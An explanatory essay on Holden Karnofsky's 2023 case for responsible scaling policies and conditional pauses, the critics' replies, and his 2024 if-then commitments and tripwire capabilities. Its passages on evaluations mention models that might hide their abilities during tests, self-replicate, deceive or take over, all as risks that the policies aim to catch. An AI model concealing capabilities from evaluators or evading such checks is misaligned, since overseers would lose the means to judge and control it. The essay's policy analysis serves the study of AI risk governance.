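# Holden Karnofsky's "We're Not Ready": responsible scaling policies as a path to conditional pauses

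## What Karnofsky argued in October 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which model abilities would make it stop until it has better protections. Holden Karnofsky argued for such policies in *We're Not Ready*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong on 27 October 2023. He also wrote that he would halt the advance of AI immediately if the decision were his. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to his Carnegie Endowment biography.

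The argument over pausing had begun seven months earlier, on 22 March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

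METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals, took a different line in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which it published on 26 September. A good policy, in METR's view, has five parts:

- **Limits:** the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe.
- **Protections:** the safeguards that a developer needs to contain the risk.
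- **Evaluation:** tests that catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly.
- **Accountability:** ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word and does not rewrite the policy in a hurry.

METR also proposed an escape clause that would, in some scenarios, let a developer keep scaling if it considers its competitors' scaling unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

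Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had adopted a policy of this kind on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of further models if its safety measures fell behind the level its models were reaching (Anthropic, 2023).

METR thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing and language of RSPs, while crediting the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design. Karnofsky had announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would explore safety standards for AI companies, enforced at first by the companies themselves. The essay opens by disclosing that he is married to the president of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In March 2023 he had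 reported that 80% of her Anthropic equity and none of her OpenAI equity was pledged to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. In 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), the reader Adam Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose financially from an AI pause. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity, and that he could not claim impartiality while married to the president of an AI company, whether or not she held equity. The pause that Karnofsky called ideal would have cost his household a great deal, but the policy he promoted in practice was one that Anthropic had already adopted.

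### Unreadiness

By default, Karnofsky thinks scientific progress is good and worries about it are overblown. He makes exceptions for AI and for advances in biology that could help people build advanced bioweapons, because of the speed and scale of what could happen. He had explained why speed matters in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. If society could adapt to problems as they appeared, Karnofsky said, he would be tempted to work on something else. But once AI systems can do roughly what human researchers do, their owners can make enormous numbers of copies and use them to develop better AI. He pictured AI going from nearly human abilities to very powerful ones in months or years, so protections that take longer than that to build have to exist beforehand.

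Karnofsky saw a risk of more than 10% that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as rapidly and radically as the largest technological shifts of the past, would arrive within a few years. If developers built it fairly soon and on something like the current path, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, at between 10 and 90%. That range is too wide to be a precise estimate, but his argument depends only on the lower end, and he himself glossed the range as "above 10%". Multiplying the two lower bounds, which he did not do, gives a chance of at least 1% that transformative AI comes within a few years and leads to such a world, so even his minimum figures imply a serious risk.

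He gave no derivation for either figure, and he called timelines "very debatable". He said that one protection, good enough information security, could take years to build. Another, alignment (the science of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was so young that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs would come, and even decades of hard work "might or might not be enough". In the interview he said that he would still work full time on AI even if every system did exactly what humans wanted, because whoever led the race, or was least cautious, could end up with a great deal of power, and because nobody had decent rules for the treatment of digital minds.

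### The pause Karnofsky would have chosen

"If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", Karnofsky wrote in the heading of the next part. He meant a global pause, backed by regulation, in a hypothetical world where everybody shared his view of the risks and still held it after deliberation. It would have covered all investment in, and work on, three activities:

- general improvement of AI capabilities beyond the best existing systems, including the training of larger language models;
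- production of more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips;
- algorithmic innovations that could contribute significantly to more capable AI.

During a pause, people could have kept improving AI for particular uses such as search, or making it harder to trick models into harmful answers. Karnofsky admitted that policy could not perfectly separate this work from the work to be paused.

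The pause Karnofsky described had no fixed length. It would end once it was clear how to advance AI by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before anyone went further. This might mean a long series of pauses and small steps. He found it plausible that the whole process should take decades or more, and he thought it would require a scientific understanding of AI good enough to guarantee that developers would quickly notice the first signs of danger. The open letter of March was more modest. Its signatories wanted at least six months without larger training runs, and said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

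Karnofsky had not held this view a few years earlier, and he gave several reasons for the change. One was that, by 2023, he thought the best models had become capable enough for researchers to learn a huge amount about alignment from them without building anything stronger. When existing models are too weak to learn much from, a pause is a real loss because it deprives researchers of stronger models to study.

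The remaining reasons concern the danger of continuing. It had become hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a model capable of causing a catastrophe, or that "post-training enhancements" would. These are improvements such as better fine-tuning, new tools or new ways of prompting, which make an existing model more useful without an expensive new training run. They also make theft more dangerous. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and the weights spread widely, nobody could withdraw them. A model that was harmless when stolen might become dangerous two years later, when somebody found a better way to use it. A developer with poor security therefore adds to the risk by training a slightly larger model, even if it never releases that model. Karnofsky believed that security at the time was far from adequate and that no quick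 fix existed.

Karnofsky thought the right moment for a global pause had already come, but he doubted that campaigners could get one.

### What might come instead

Karnofsky feared that a campaign for a pause might lead to a "partial pause". Some countries might stop AI development, and researchers would move to those that did not. Governments might write rules so full of loopholes that compliance was effectively voluntary. Then the people most worried about the risks would withdraw from AI development while the least worried raced ahead, and protections would fall even further behind capabilities. Rules aimed at the wrong target, such as limits on releasing language models but not on training them, could have the same effect. He had made a similar argument in an earlier EA Forum comment (listed under *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*), where he called partial progress towards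 slowing AI worse than none if it held back only the relatively cautious developers. By October he was less categorical, writing that it was "much harder" to say whether the various partial pauses would be good.

Karnofsky also worried about a temporary ban on large training runs that left hardware and algorithms free to improve. If, for illustration, the stock of suitable chips doubled every year and better algorithms also doubled what each chip could achieve, the first company to resume after a two-year ban could train a model with sixteen times the effective computing power of the last one. Without the ban, the same growth would have come in stages, giving researchers intermediate models to study and governments time to react. Karnofsky thought that such an "unpause" might lead to much faster progress than if there had been no ban, and to a more intense international race. He thought it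 could result from a new method of scaling that the legal text did not cover, protective measures that looked attractive but were insufficient, or a public feeling that the pause's advocates had raised a false alarm.

He then considered two hypothetical cases. In the first, the United States legislates a moratorium on training runs that use more computing power than a threshold set at the level of the best existing models. Public support is broad, if not overwhelming, and the implicit intention is to keep the moratorium until there is a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no sign yet of enforcement abroad and no limits on hardware, algorithms or post-training enhancements. He thought the second case would be bad. In it, a president pauses scaling by executive order, enforcement is spotty, hardware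 and algorithms are again not limited, and the next president from the other party will probably overturn the order.

The moratorium and the order are technically similar. Both let chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers could use the accumulated progress once either measure ended, and the law in his example is also weakly enforced at first. They differ in how long they are likely to last and in what they would signal to the rest of the world. Karnofsky hoped that an act of Congress with public support would signal the seriousness of the threat so strongly that better enforcement, foreign cooperation and work on protections would follow. An order that everybody expects to lapse sends no such signal, and it lapses before the protections are ready. His judgement of the moratorium therefore depends on a forecast of political momentum. Without that momentum, the law would have much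 the same faults as the order. He professed "very low confidence" in his view of the moratorium and called his view of the order a guess.

Despite these doubts, Karnofsky thought that at least someone should be trying to win a pause, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilised. He had no settled view on whether he should advocate any particular policy himself. If many more people turned out to agree with him than seemed to, he did not want to be "even a small obstacle to big things happening".

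### The case for a conditional pause

Karnofsky preferred to work for a conditional pause rather than an unconditional one, which would begin immediately, whatever tests show. A conditional pause begins only when a stated condition is met, for example when a model shows a certain dangerous ability before its developer has the protections to match. He thought this kind might win support from people who would reject an immediate halt, and he described three such groups. The first finds the risks far-off or ridiculous. The second takes them seriously but expects protections to improve in time, and sees larger models as helpful because much alignment research goes better with more advanced systems. The third thinks the risks are real but perhaps small, and cares more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

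People who oppose a pause now may still accept a promise to stop later. Those who find the danger ridiculous should expect the condition never to be met, so the promise requires little beyond the tests. Those who expect protections to keep pace with AI capabilities should expect any halt to be short or unnecessary. METR similarly argued that if the evaluations are accurate enough, development stops where dangerous capabilities appear and continues where the worries were overblown. People concerned with national advantage are harder to satisfy, because a halt would forfeit the lead they want to protect. METR's escape clause is a concession to them, but every such concession makes it less certain that a developer will stop when the condition is met.

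Anthropic's first policy illustrates how the promise was supposed to work. Anthropic classed Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not pose a significant risk of catastrophe, defined as damage on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic committed to testing for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

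If a test triggered before the required security was in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious and replacing it, or after putting the protections for the next level in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and decide whether to delete them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement Anthropic prepared for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Critics soon disputed whether the conditions could ever force a pause.

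Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 in its policy and promised only to do so before training an ASL-3 model. It also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would have had to consult governments first. This exception is narrower than METR's escape clause, which a developer could invoke if it judged any competitor's scaling unacceptably risky.

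Such gaps did not trouble Karnofsky much, because he valued early policies as drafts. He thought the best possible regulation would be very hard to get right, and that even his own ideal pause would be hugely difficult to design in detail. His instinct was therefore to let somebody make a first attempt, learn from its shortcomings and try again. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the results, and that regulators could later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had run them. The conditions for a pause could also change, since agreeing that certain findings would justify one does not rule out others. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was agreeing that the world had to prepare for a pause at all.

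Karnofsky saw a danger that governments would treat company promises as a solution. He wrote that regulation would be necessary, that RSPs alone were "not enough", and that the eventual rules should "almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves". METR had edited its page on RSPs on 26 October, the day before his essay, after readers worried that it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be achieved globally and reliably.

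### Premises and political bets

The table sets out the steps of the argument and the kind of claim each one makes.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI may arrive before adequate protections exist | Forecast about technology |
| A global pause on capabilities, hardware and algorithms would therefore be right | Judgement about acceptable risk |
| A campaign for an immediate pause may well produce only a partial one | Empirical bet on politics |
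| Some partial pauses would be worse than none | Bet on politics and on how quickly progress would resume |
| Many people who reject an immediate pause would accept a conditional one | Empirical bet on politics |
| Wider agreement would make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get | Empirical bet on politics |
| Governments would treat company policies as a minimum | Empirical bet on politics |
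| Tests would reveal the danger in time, and companies would then stop | Bet on science and on corporate conduct |

Karnofsky supported the political bets mostly with his own impressions of what people believed, and cited no polls or history of earlier industry standards. He said little about the last premise. METR was more open about the scientific half of it, warning that the study of such evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. On corporate conduct, Anthropic argued when it announced its policy that a company which may not scale until it solves a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. It hoped for a "race to the top" if its competitors adopted the same standard. The incentive is weaker if they do not, because a company that keeps its promise can then fall behind.

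Karnofsky argued that company policies would serve as a minimum. If there is strong political support for rules well beyond what companies want, he wrote, governments will treat an industry scheme as a floor. If there isn't, having industry standards that include conditional pauses at all is a major gain. The policies seem to help in both cases, but the argument takes the level of political support as given, and RSPs might change it. A legislator who would have voted for strict rules may feel less need to do so once the leading companies have promised to stop on their own, and the policies would then have weakened the support that stricter regulation depends on. Karnofsky knew of this risk and judged it "relatively low and worth it". Resisting an improvement because others might mistake it for enough felt "icky" to him, in a way he found hard to articulate.

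## The objections of autumn 2023 and the replies

When Karnofsky posted his essay, people had been arguing about RSPs for about a month, mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Nearly all of them already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether RSPs would bring a pause closer or delay it. Some critics commented on Karnofsky's essay, while others attacked RSPs in general. Several of their objections concern Anthropic's policy or METR's page more than anything Karnofsky wrote.

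### Hubinger's defence

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, made the boldest case for RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (14 October 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and can campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He added that even people who want AI development to stop altogether would do best to ask for thresholds that no company can meet.

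Hubinger's plan depends on two kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as replicating itself without human help, and safety evaluations measure whether it would try. He thought that careful researchers could already do capability evaluations reliably, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations. Companies would therefore start with capability evaluations, and governments would turn the companies' policies into law. By the time models might be capable of taking over, researchers would need a test of whether a developer understands its model well enough to rule out deception. A company that failed this test would have to stop scaling until it understood its models better.

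Hubinger also argued on political grounds that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they will accept strict rules for models that do not exist yet. He added that political influence grows with use, as it does for American presidents who get their bills through Congress, and that once most companies have made a promise, a government can easily see what to do about those that haven't.

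He was less fair to the campaign for a pause, which he called "nebulous" because it asked for no particular policy. The open letter of March had named a threshold, GPT-4, and a minimum length for the pause. Greg Colbourn, a pause advocate, found the complaint enraging: "Stop building bigger AIs! It's that simple." The letter lacked a precise condition for resuming, but so did Hubinger's plan, which called for an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests for the most dangerous models would later go. The two sides differed mainly over whether to stop before or after those tests existed.

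### Would the conditions ever bind?

Akash Wasil, who worked on AI policy, told Hubinger that a good RSP would commit a company to specific tests for specific dangerous abilities, and set out what the company would do if a model scored too high. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Wasil complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Hubinger replied that Wasil could not have read the policy, and pointed to its requirements for ASL-3.

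Anthropic had promised to secure the weights of an ASL-3 model so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It listed the security measures in an appendix. Before Anthropic released such a model, world-class experts would also have to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

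Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sided with Wasil and called the security measures a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted. He said the work would be expensive, but he could not imagine Anthropic wanting to keep scaling and being unable to. He compared the promise to OpenAI's pledge to spend part of its computing power on alignment, which he said nobody would call a conditional pause. Hubinger answered that Anthropic had to finish the checklist before it had an ASL-3 model, so it might have to stop and wait.

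Suppose a model in training triggers the ASL-3 tests in March, but the security work will take until June. Anthropic must then halt training for three months. It could have avoided the halt by starting the work earlier, and it can probably shorten it by hiring more engineers. A company has to halt if it is late, but it can always meet the security requirement with enough time and effort. Hubinger conceded this, calling it "a relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause". The test in which experts attack the model is harder to meet, because the result depends on how the model behaves, which no budget can guarantee. But that test governs release, and Habryka doubted that much of the risk came from releasing models.

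A long halt could therefore come only from ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. Hubinger himself pointed out that ASL-3 had a lower limit but no upper one, so it would eventually include models that could threaten humanity's existence unless ASL-4 was defined to cover them. Habryka discussed the gap in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who described Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the most important questions. Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and fairly specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed, but worried about the other 40%, in which the promise would have quietened Anthropic's critics and Anthropic would then have failed to keep it. As Hubinger pointed out, Anthropic did later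 define ASL-4 thresholds, for weapons and for automated AI research, and tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release.

Habryka's objection holds against the 2023 policy, which could force a delay but was unlikely to force a long pause. It does not refute conditional pauses in general, because a company can also commit to conditions it does not control. One reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested requiring an external board's approval for further scaling, and noted that Anthropic had chosen not to include anything like this.

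### The burden of proof

Wasil's deeper complaint was that the advocates of RSPs had settled for too little. As he understood it, the companies had refused any scheme that required them to show that scaling was safe, so the advocates asked them only to check whether a model was about to kill everyone, and to consider stopping if it was. He did not want regulators to build on that weaker request.

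Another commenter replied that a good RSP does put the burden on the company, which must produce a convincing safety argument before each risky step. Anthropic's argument was that its tests showed the model had not reached ASL-3, so the model was probably safe. The commenter thought this kept the risk below 1% for the time being, but expected the argument to fail eventually, because a model might learn to hide its abilities during a test or its abilities might jump between tests.

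An argument of this kind depends on reliable tests. David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed with Hubinger's claim that capability evaluations could be reliable. He wrote that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, and that a model connected to other tools can do much more than the model alone. Hubinger admitted that he had probably overstated the claim. He still thought the problem was manageable, partly because techniques such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, did not help much on most tasks. Krueger's warning has held up better, since developers have since trained models to reason at length, with large gains on hard problems.

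Karnofsky asked Wasil how high a burden of proof he had in mind. He argued that if a company had to rule out the possibility that someone would steal its model and later find a way to make it dangerous, nobody would know how to do it, and the requirement would amount to an immediate pause. This reply is awkward because Karnofsky's essay had used the same danger to explain why the world should pause. He rejected the stricter burden because he thought an immediate pause was unachievable, but he had not shown that the stricter burden was wrong.

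The two sides disagree about what should happen when the tests find nothing dangerous. Anthropic's policy lets the company continue scaling. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted the opposite default, in which a company may not proceed until it has shown outsiders that scaling is safe. He wrote in reply to Hubinger that a company that pauses "until" it is satisfied faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it did to scale. Hubinger's plan would also reverse the default, but only for models that might be capable of taking over. One of his critics suggested adding the stricter requirement immediately, by stating what a future test must achieve and naming people who would have to approve it, such as any two of Krueger and the researchers Wei Dai and Abram Demski. Hubinger thought that any test of understanding written in 2023 would be too easy to game. That is a good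 reason to leave the test unspecified, but a policy could still name the judges in advance. Wasil was therefore right about where the early policies placed the burden of proof.

### A compromise with whom?

Karnofsky had called RSPs a "robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine". Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, replied that strong pushback from people who wanted more caution proved him wrong. Another commenter, Malo, thought "people who have different views" meant only the three groups Karnofsky had described, all of them less worried than he was. Campos answered that Karnofsky should then have written "people who are more optimistic than me". He said the same method would let someone call a global limit on computing power a compromise with everybody, then add in a footnote that "everybody" meant only pessimists.

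Karnofsky confirmed Malo's reading. He thought compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress, given opinion at the time.

The commenter aysja questioned whether compromise was appropriate at all, arguing that if somebody wants to kill you, you do not negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Aysja admitted that the comparison was extreme, but pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated a 10 to 25% chance that AI would cause a massive catastrophe or end the human race. Karnofsky replied that compromise counted in favour of RSPs because it could unite more people, but that it did not settle the matter.

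The objections show that Karnofsky overstated his case when he called responsible scaling policies a "robustly" good compromise. The strategy may still be sound, since a law needs the votes of people who are not yet worried, and a milder proposal could win them over. But Karnofsky had no evidence that this was happening, and the proposal was already losing him the support of people who shared his fears.

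### False reassurance

If companies may scale as long as they pass a test, they have a reason to work on passing it. aysja expected them to care more about ticking the box than about being safe, which would make their systems look safer than they were. Habryka made a similar point in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, doubting that anyone could design a safety benchmark that would withstand billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure. Greenblatt thought it feasible to build tests that show when a model is becoming dangerous, but agreed that benchmarks for when a company may resume scaling were "very tricky". Conditional pauses need both, and a paused company would have most reason to game the second kind.

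RSPs might also reassure governments too easily. Wasil thought that the British government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety, wanted something substantial to show voters. If companies offered it a weak scheme, it could declare the problem solved and waste a rare moment of political attention. Many critics thought the word "responsible" made this risk worse. Habryka preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", and Karnofsky leaned towards agreeing that RSPs needed another name.

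The commenter aysja thought Karnofsky's distaste for resisting improvements misdescribed the critics, who did not believe RSPs were an improvement if people mistook them for a solution. Another commenter added that the critics wanted something different from RSPs and were not defending the status quo. In a later reply to Wasil, Karnofsky accepted that a partial improvement can do net harm. He still thought it better to say "This is an improvement but insufficient", take the improvement, and trust oneself to win the argument about the rest. He wrote that people can agree fairly easily that a measure is better than nothing, but much less easily that it is better than the best alternative they might otherwise have achieved.

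Paul Christiano, who had designed much of the RSP idea, treated the disagreement as an empirical question about whether RSPs help or hinder regulation. In an essay that October, he wrote that good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but that a great deal of risk would remain and RSPs were no substitute for regulation. He believed RSPs would make effective regulation more likely by showing governments which precautions work and by making serious precautions seem legitimate. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made regulation harder.

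The critics won the smaller part of this argument, which was about how clearly supporters had said that voluntary commitments were not enough. METR now says it expects such commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and Karnofsky granted that early communications could have stressed the point more. Nobody in 2023 could settle the larger question of whether Karnofsky's advice to take the improvement and keep arguing would work. It works if political attention lasts, or if, as Hubinger believed, each success creates more of it, but it fails if governments will act only once. It also requires people who call voluntary commitments insufficient to be heard as widely as the companies that call their own policies responsible.

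### Risk management

Campos published the most systematic attack, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), two days before Karnofsky's essay. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Those industries first decide how much risk they will accept. They then look for everything that could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and severity of each failure, and change the design until the total risk falls below the limit. American regulators require a reactor design to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

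Campos found three main faults in RSPs by comparison.

- **No numerical limits.** Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. METR had suggested worrying about a model that could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of specialists in making bioweapons, and he wanted to know why it would be acceptable for a tenth of them to manage it.
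- **No systematic search for risks.** The policies covered dangers that their authors had already thought of. Nuclear accidents tend to surprise the engineers, as Chernobyl did.
- **An escape clause.** Campos called METR's version the "white knight clause", because it would let a good company race ahead to protect the world from bad ones. Every AI company believes that it is one of the good ones, so in his view the clause cancels the commitment. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form.

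A defender of RSPs found the essay frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but said the real dispute was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to get later. Christiano had raised the same question, and it does not address any of the three faults.

The demand for numbers is the hardest objection to judge. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works and can estimate how often its parts fail, whereas nobody understood large language models nearly as well. When Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, their informal guesses were several times above 1% and went as high as 5%. But a company can choose a limit without an accurate measurement. It can say that it will accept no more than one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe, and outsiders can then ask whether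 it has grounds to believe it is below that limit. Campos proposed that an independent group of forecasters and risk experts try to estimate the risks, starting with the yearly likelihood that particular states would steal an ASL-3 model.

He was also not persuaded by the defence that the policies were first versions. He asked for an example of any industry that had substantially raised its standards within five years, and noted that aviation had needed decades and many crashes. Karnofsky replied that individual companies revise their policies faster than whole industries revise their standards. That is plausible, but companies can loosen their policies just as quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026.

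### Politics and candour

Other critics thought Karnofsky had given up on an immediate pause too soon. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, commented under the essay that recent surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. He thought effective altruists had a "policy fetish", and argued that if the public came to see the pursuit of human-level AI as reckless, it could shame researchers, funders and suppliers into stopping, without a law that companies could evade. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he feared the companies were already too powerful for this to work. Miller answered that they employed a few thousand people in a world of eight billion, and Kokotajlo said he hoped Miller was right.

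Greenblatt thought the public might support a halt to larger models, but doubted it would support the pause Karnofsky had described. Stopping work on hardware for more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and cause heavy job and stock market losses. People who favour a pause in a survey have not been asked to bear these losses. Stigma might also produce the result Karnofsky feared from a partial pause, by driving out the researchers who care most about their reputations.

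Wasil argued that politics had changed since the idea of RSPs took shape. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had begun to speak out about the danger, the American Senate had held hearings, and the British prime minister had called a summit. Karnofsky welcomed these changes but thought the world was still far from the point where he would rather campaign for an immediate pause than work on conditional ones. Both were making political forecasts with little evidence to support them.

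Colbourn found Karnofsky's view of the danger very close to his own, and he also wondered how far Karnofsky's conflicts of interest explained why he nevertheless favoured RSPs. Readers can check Karnofsky's reasoning, but much of it rests on hunches about what politicians and the public would accept, and a bias in those hunches would be hard to detect. His disclosure of the conflicts gives readers reason to be cautious, but they can't tell from it how much to discount his argument.

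The harshest charge was dishonesty. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who both worked at the AI company Conjecture, wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorsed RSPs because these seemed more feasible. Leahy and Alfour wrote that this was why people had often told them they held a minority view. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive, and accused Christiano of the "loudest silence".

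Commenters objected to the word "lie". One wrote that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not conceal their preference. Another asked whether most people at the organisations concerned actually held the view they were accused of hiding. The accusation against Christiano was out of date the same day, when he wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, though he found it defensible for companies to continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger.

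Leahy and Alfour had said that anybody could prove them wrong by writing publicly that, in a saner world, AI progress would stop. Karnofsky did this within days, in a heading, and gave his estimate of the risk. Wasil, who disagreed with him about RSPs, called the essay "loud and clear". From then on, Karnofsky could not fairly be accused of hiding his view, though he had already spent months promoting RSPs and wrote the essay after several people had asked where he stood. The essay did less to change the wider impression that Leahy and Alfour complained of, because an essay on the EA Forum mostly reaches people already interested in the subject. Outsiders were more likely to see METR's page, which presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground". Campos asked for a statement like Karnofsky's at the top of that page, and Karnofsky referred him to METR's recent edits, particularly a footnote.

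## If-then commitments in company policies and law, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Karnofsky took his argument to policymakers. He had moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, which published his paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* in September. An if-then commitment is a rule that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. It includes a promise to delay release or further development, if necessary, until the protections are ready. A company can adopt such a rule for itself, or a regulator can impose it. Karnofsky took the name from someone else's paper, but the same idea underlies responsible scaling policies.

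Karnofsky gives the example of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and fewer still want to, but a capable enough model could give anyone expert advice. He therefore proposed a "tripwire", a capability that triggers the need for stronger protections. He imagined an attacker with a college education, about six months, perhaps $50,000 and no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

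The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it must not release the model, or even keep a copy, until it can. Karnofsky added that this probably means pausing development at the first signs that a model is approaching the tripwire.

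In principle, a developer could test for this by giving people like the imagined attacker basic equipment and access to the model, then comparing them with a group that has only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, since a successful participant would have made a weapon. Researchers can instead use a harmless pathogen that is about as difficult to work with, or have a human expert advise participants online, note where the advice helps most, and check whether a model gives similar answers. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, often consisting only of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Karnofsky suggested a safety margin like the one in Anthropic's policy.

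He argued, as he had in 2023, that people could agree on such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger was near. He also suggested an escape clause to keep careful companies from falling behind. It would release a company from its commitments if a competitor without them was close to building more capable models. His sample wording is looser than METR's because it does not require the company to exhaust other remedies or admit that its own scaling has become unsafe.

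Karnofsky's Carnegie paper is much more reserved than his 2023 essay. He did not mention that he had wanted a global pause. He presented if-then commitments as a way to prepare for risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology", and said the framework would probably not be cautious enough for people who consider the risks huge and imminent. He had sounded much like one of those people a year earlier. He did repeat his call for regulation stricter than the companies' own policies. The reserve makes sense in a paper meant to win over readers who do not share his fears, and his essay was still online. But a legislator who read only the paper would not have learned that he had thought the best policy was to stop, and Leahy and Alfour had complained about this kind of silence.

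### What makes a good threshold

The companies' first policies contained thresholds but little explanation of how anyone had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five requirements that December:

- A plausible account connects the capability to a danger for society at large.
- The protections may be difficult to build. If they are quick and cheap, a developer should simply adopt them.
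- Without them, the potential damage is very high: some real likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough for researchers to design a demanding test from it.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The third requirement rules out many familiar worries. If criminals used AI for large-scale fraud, banks would respond to the first incidents by improving their defences, possibly with the same AI, so the losses might never reach the threshold. Karnofsky's six candidates are weapons assistance to amateurs, weapons assistance to states, much cheaper political persuasion, two forms of cyberattack, and the automation of AI research.

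Karnofsky introduced "limit evals" for the fourth requirement. These are the hardest tests that would be practical to run within a year or so. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passes, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, so he thought its developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability. This partly adopts the burden of proof that Wasil had wanted, but only for models that have passed a limit eval.

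Karnofsky also wrote that the damage protections are expected to prevent should in principle outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. He called this a high bar. The global pause he had described in 2023 was to last until the risk of going further was negligible, a far stricter standard.

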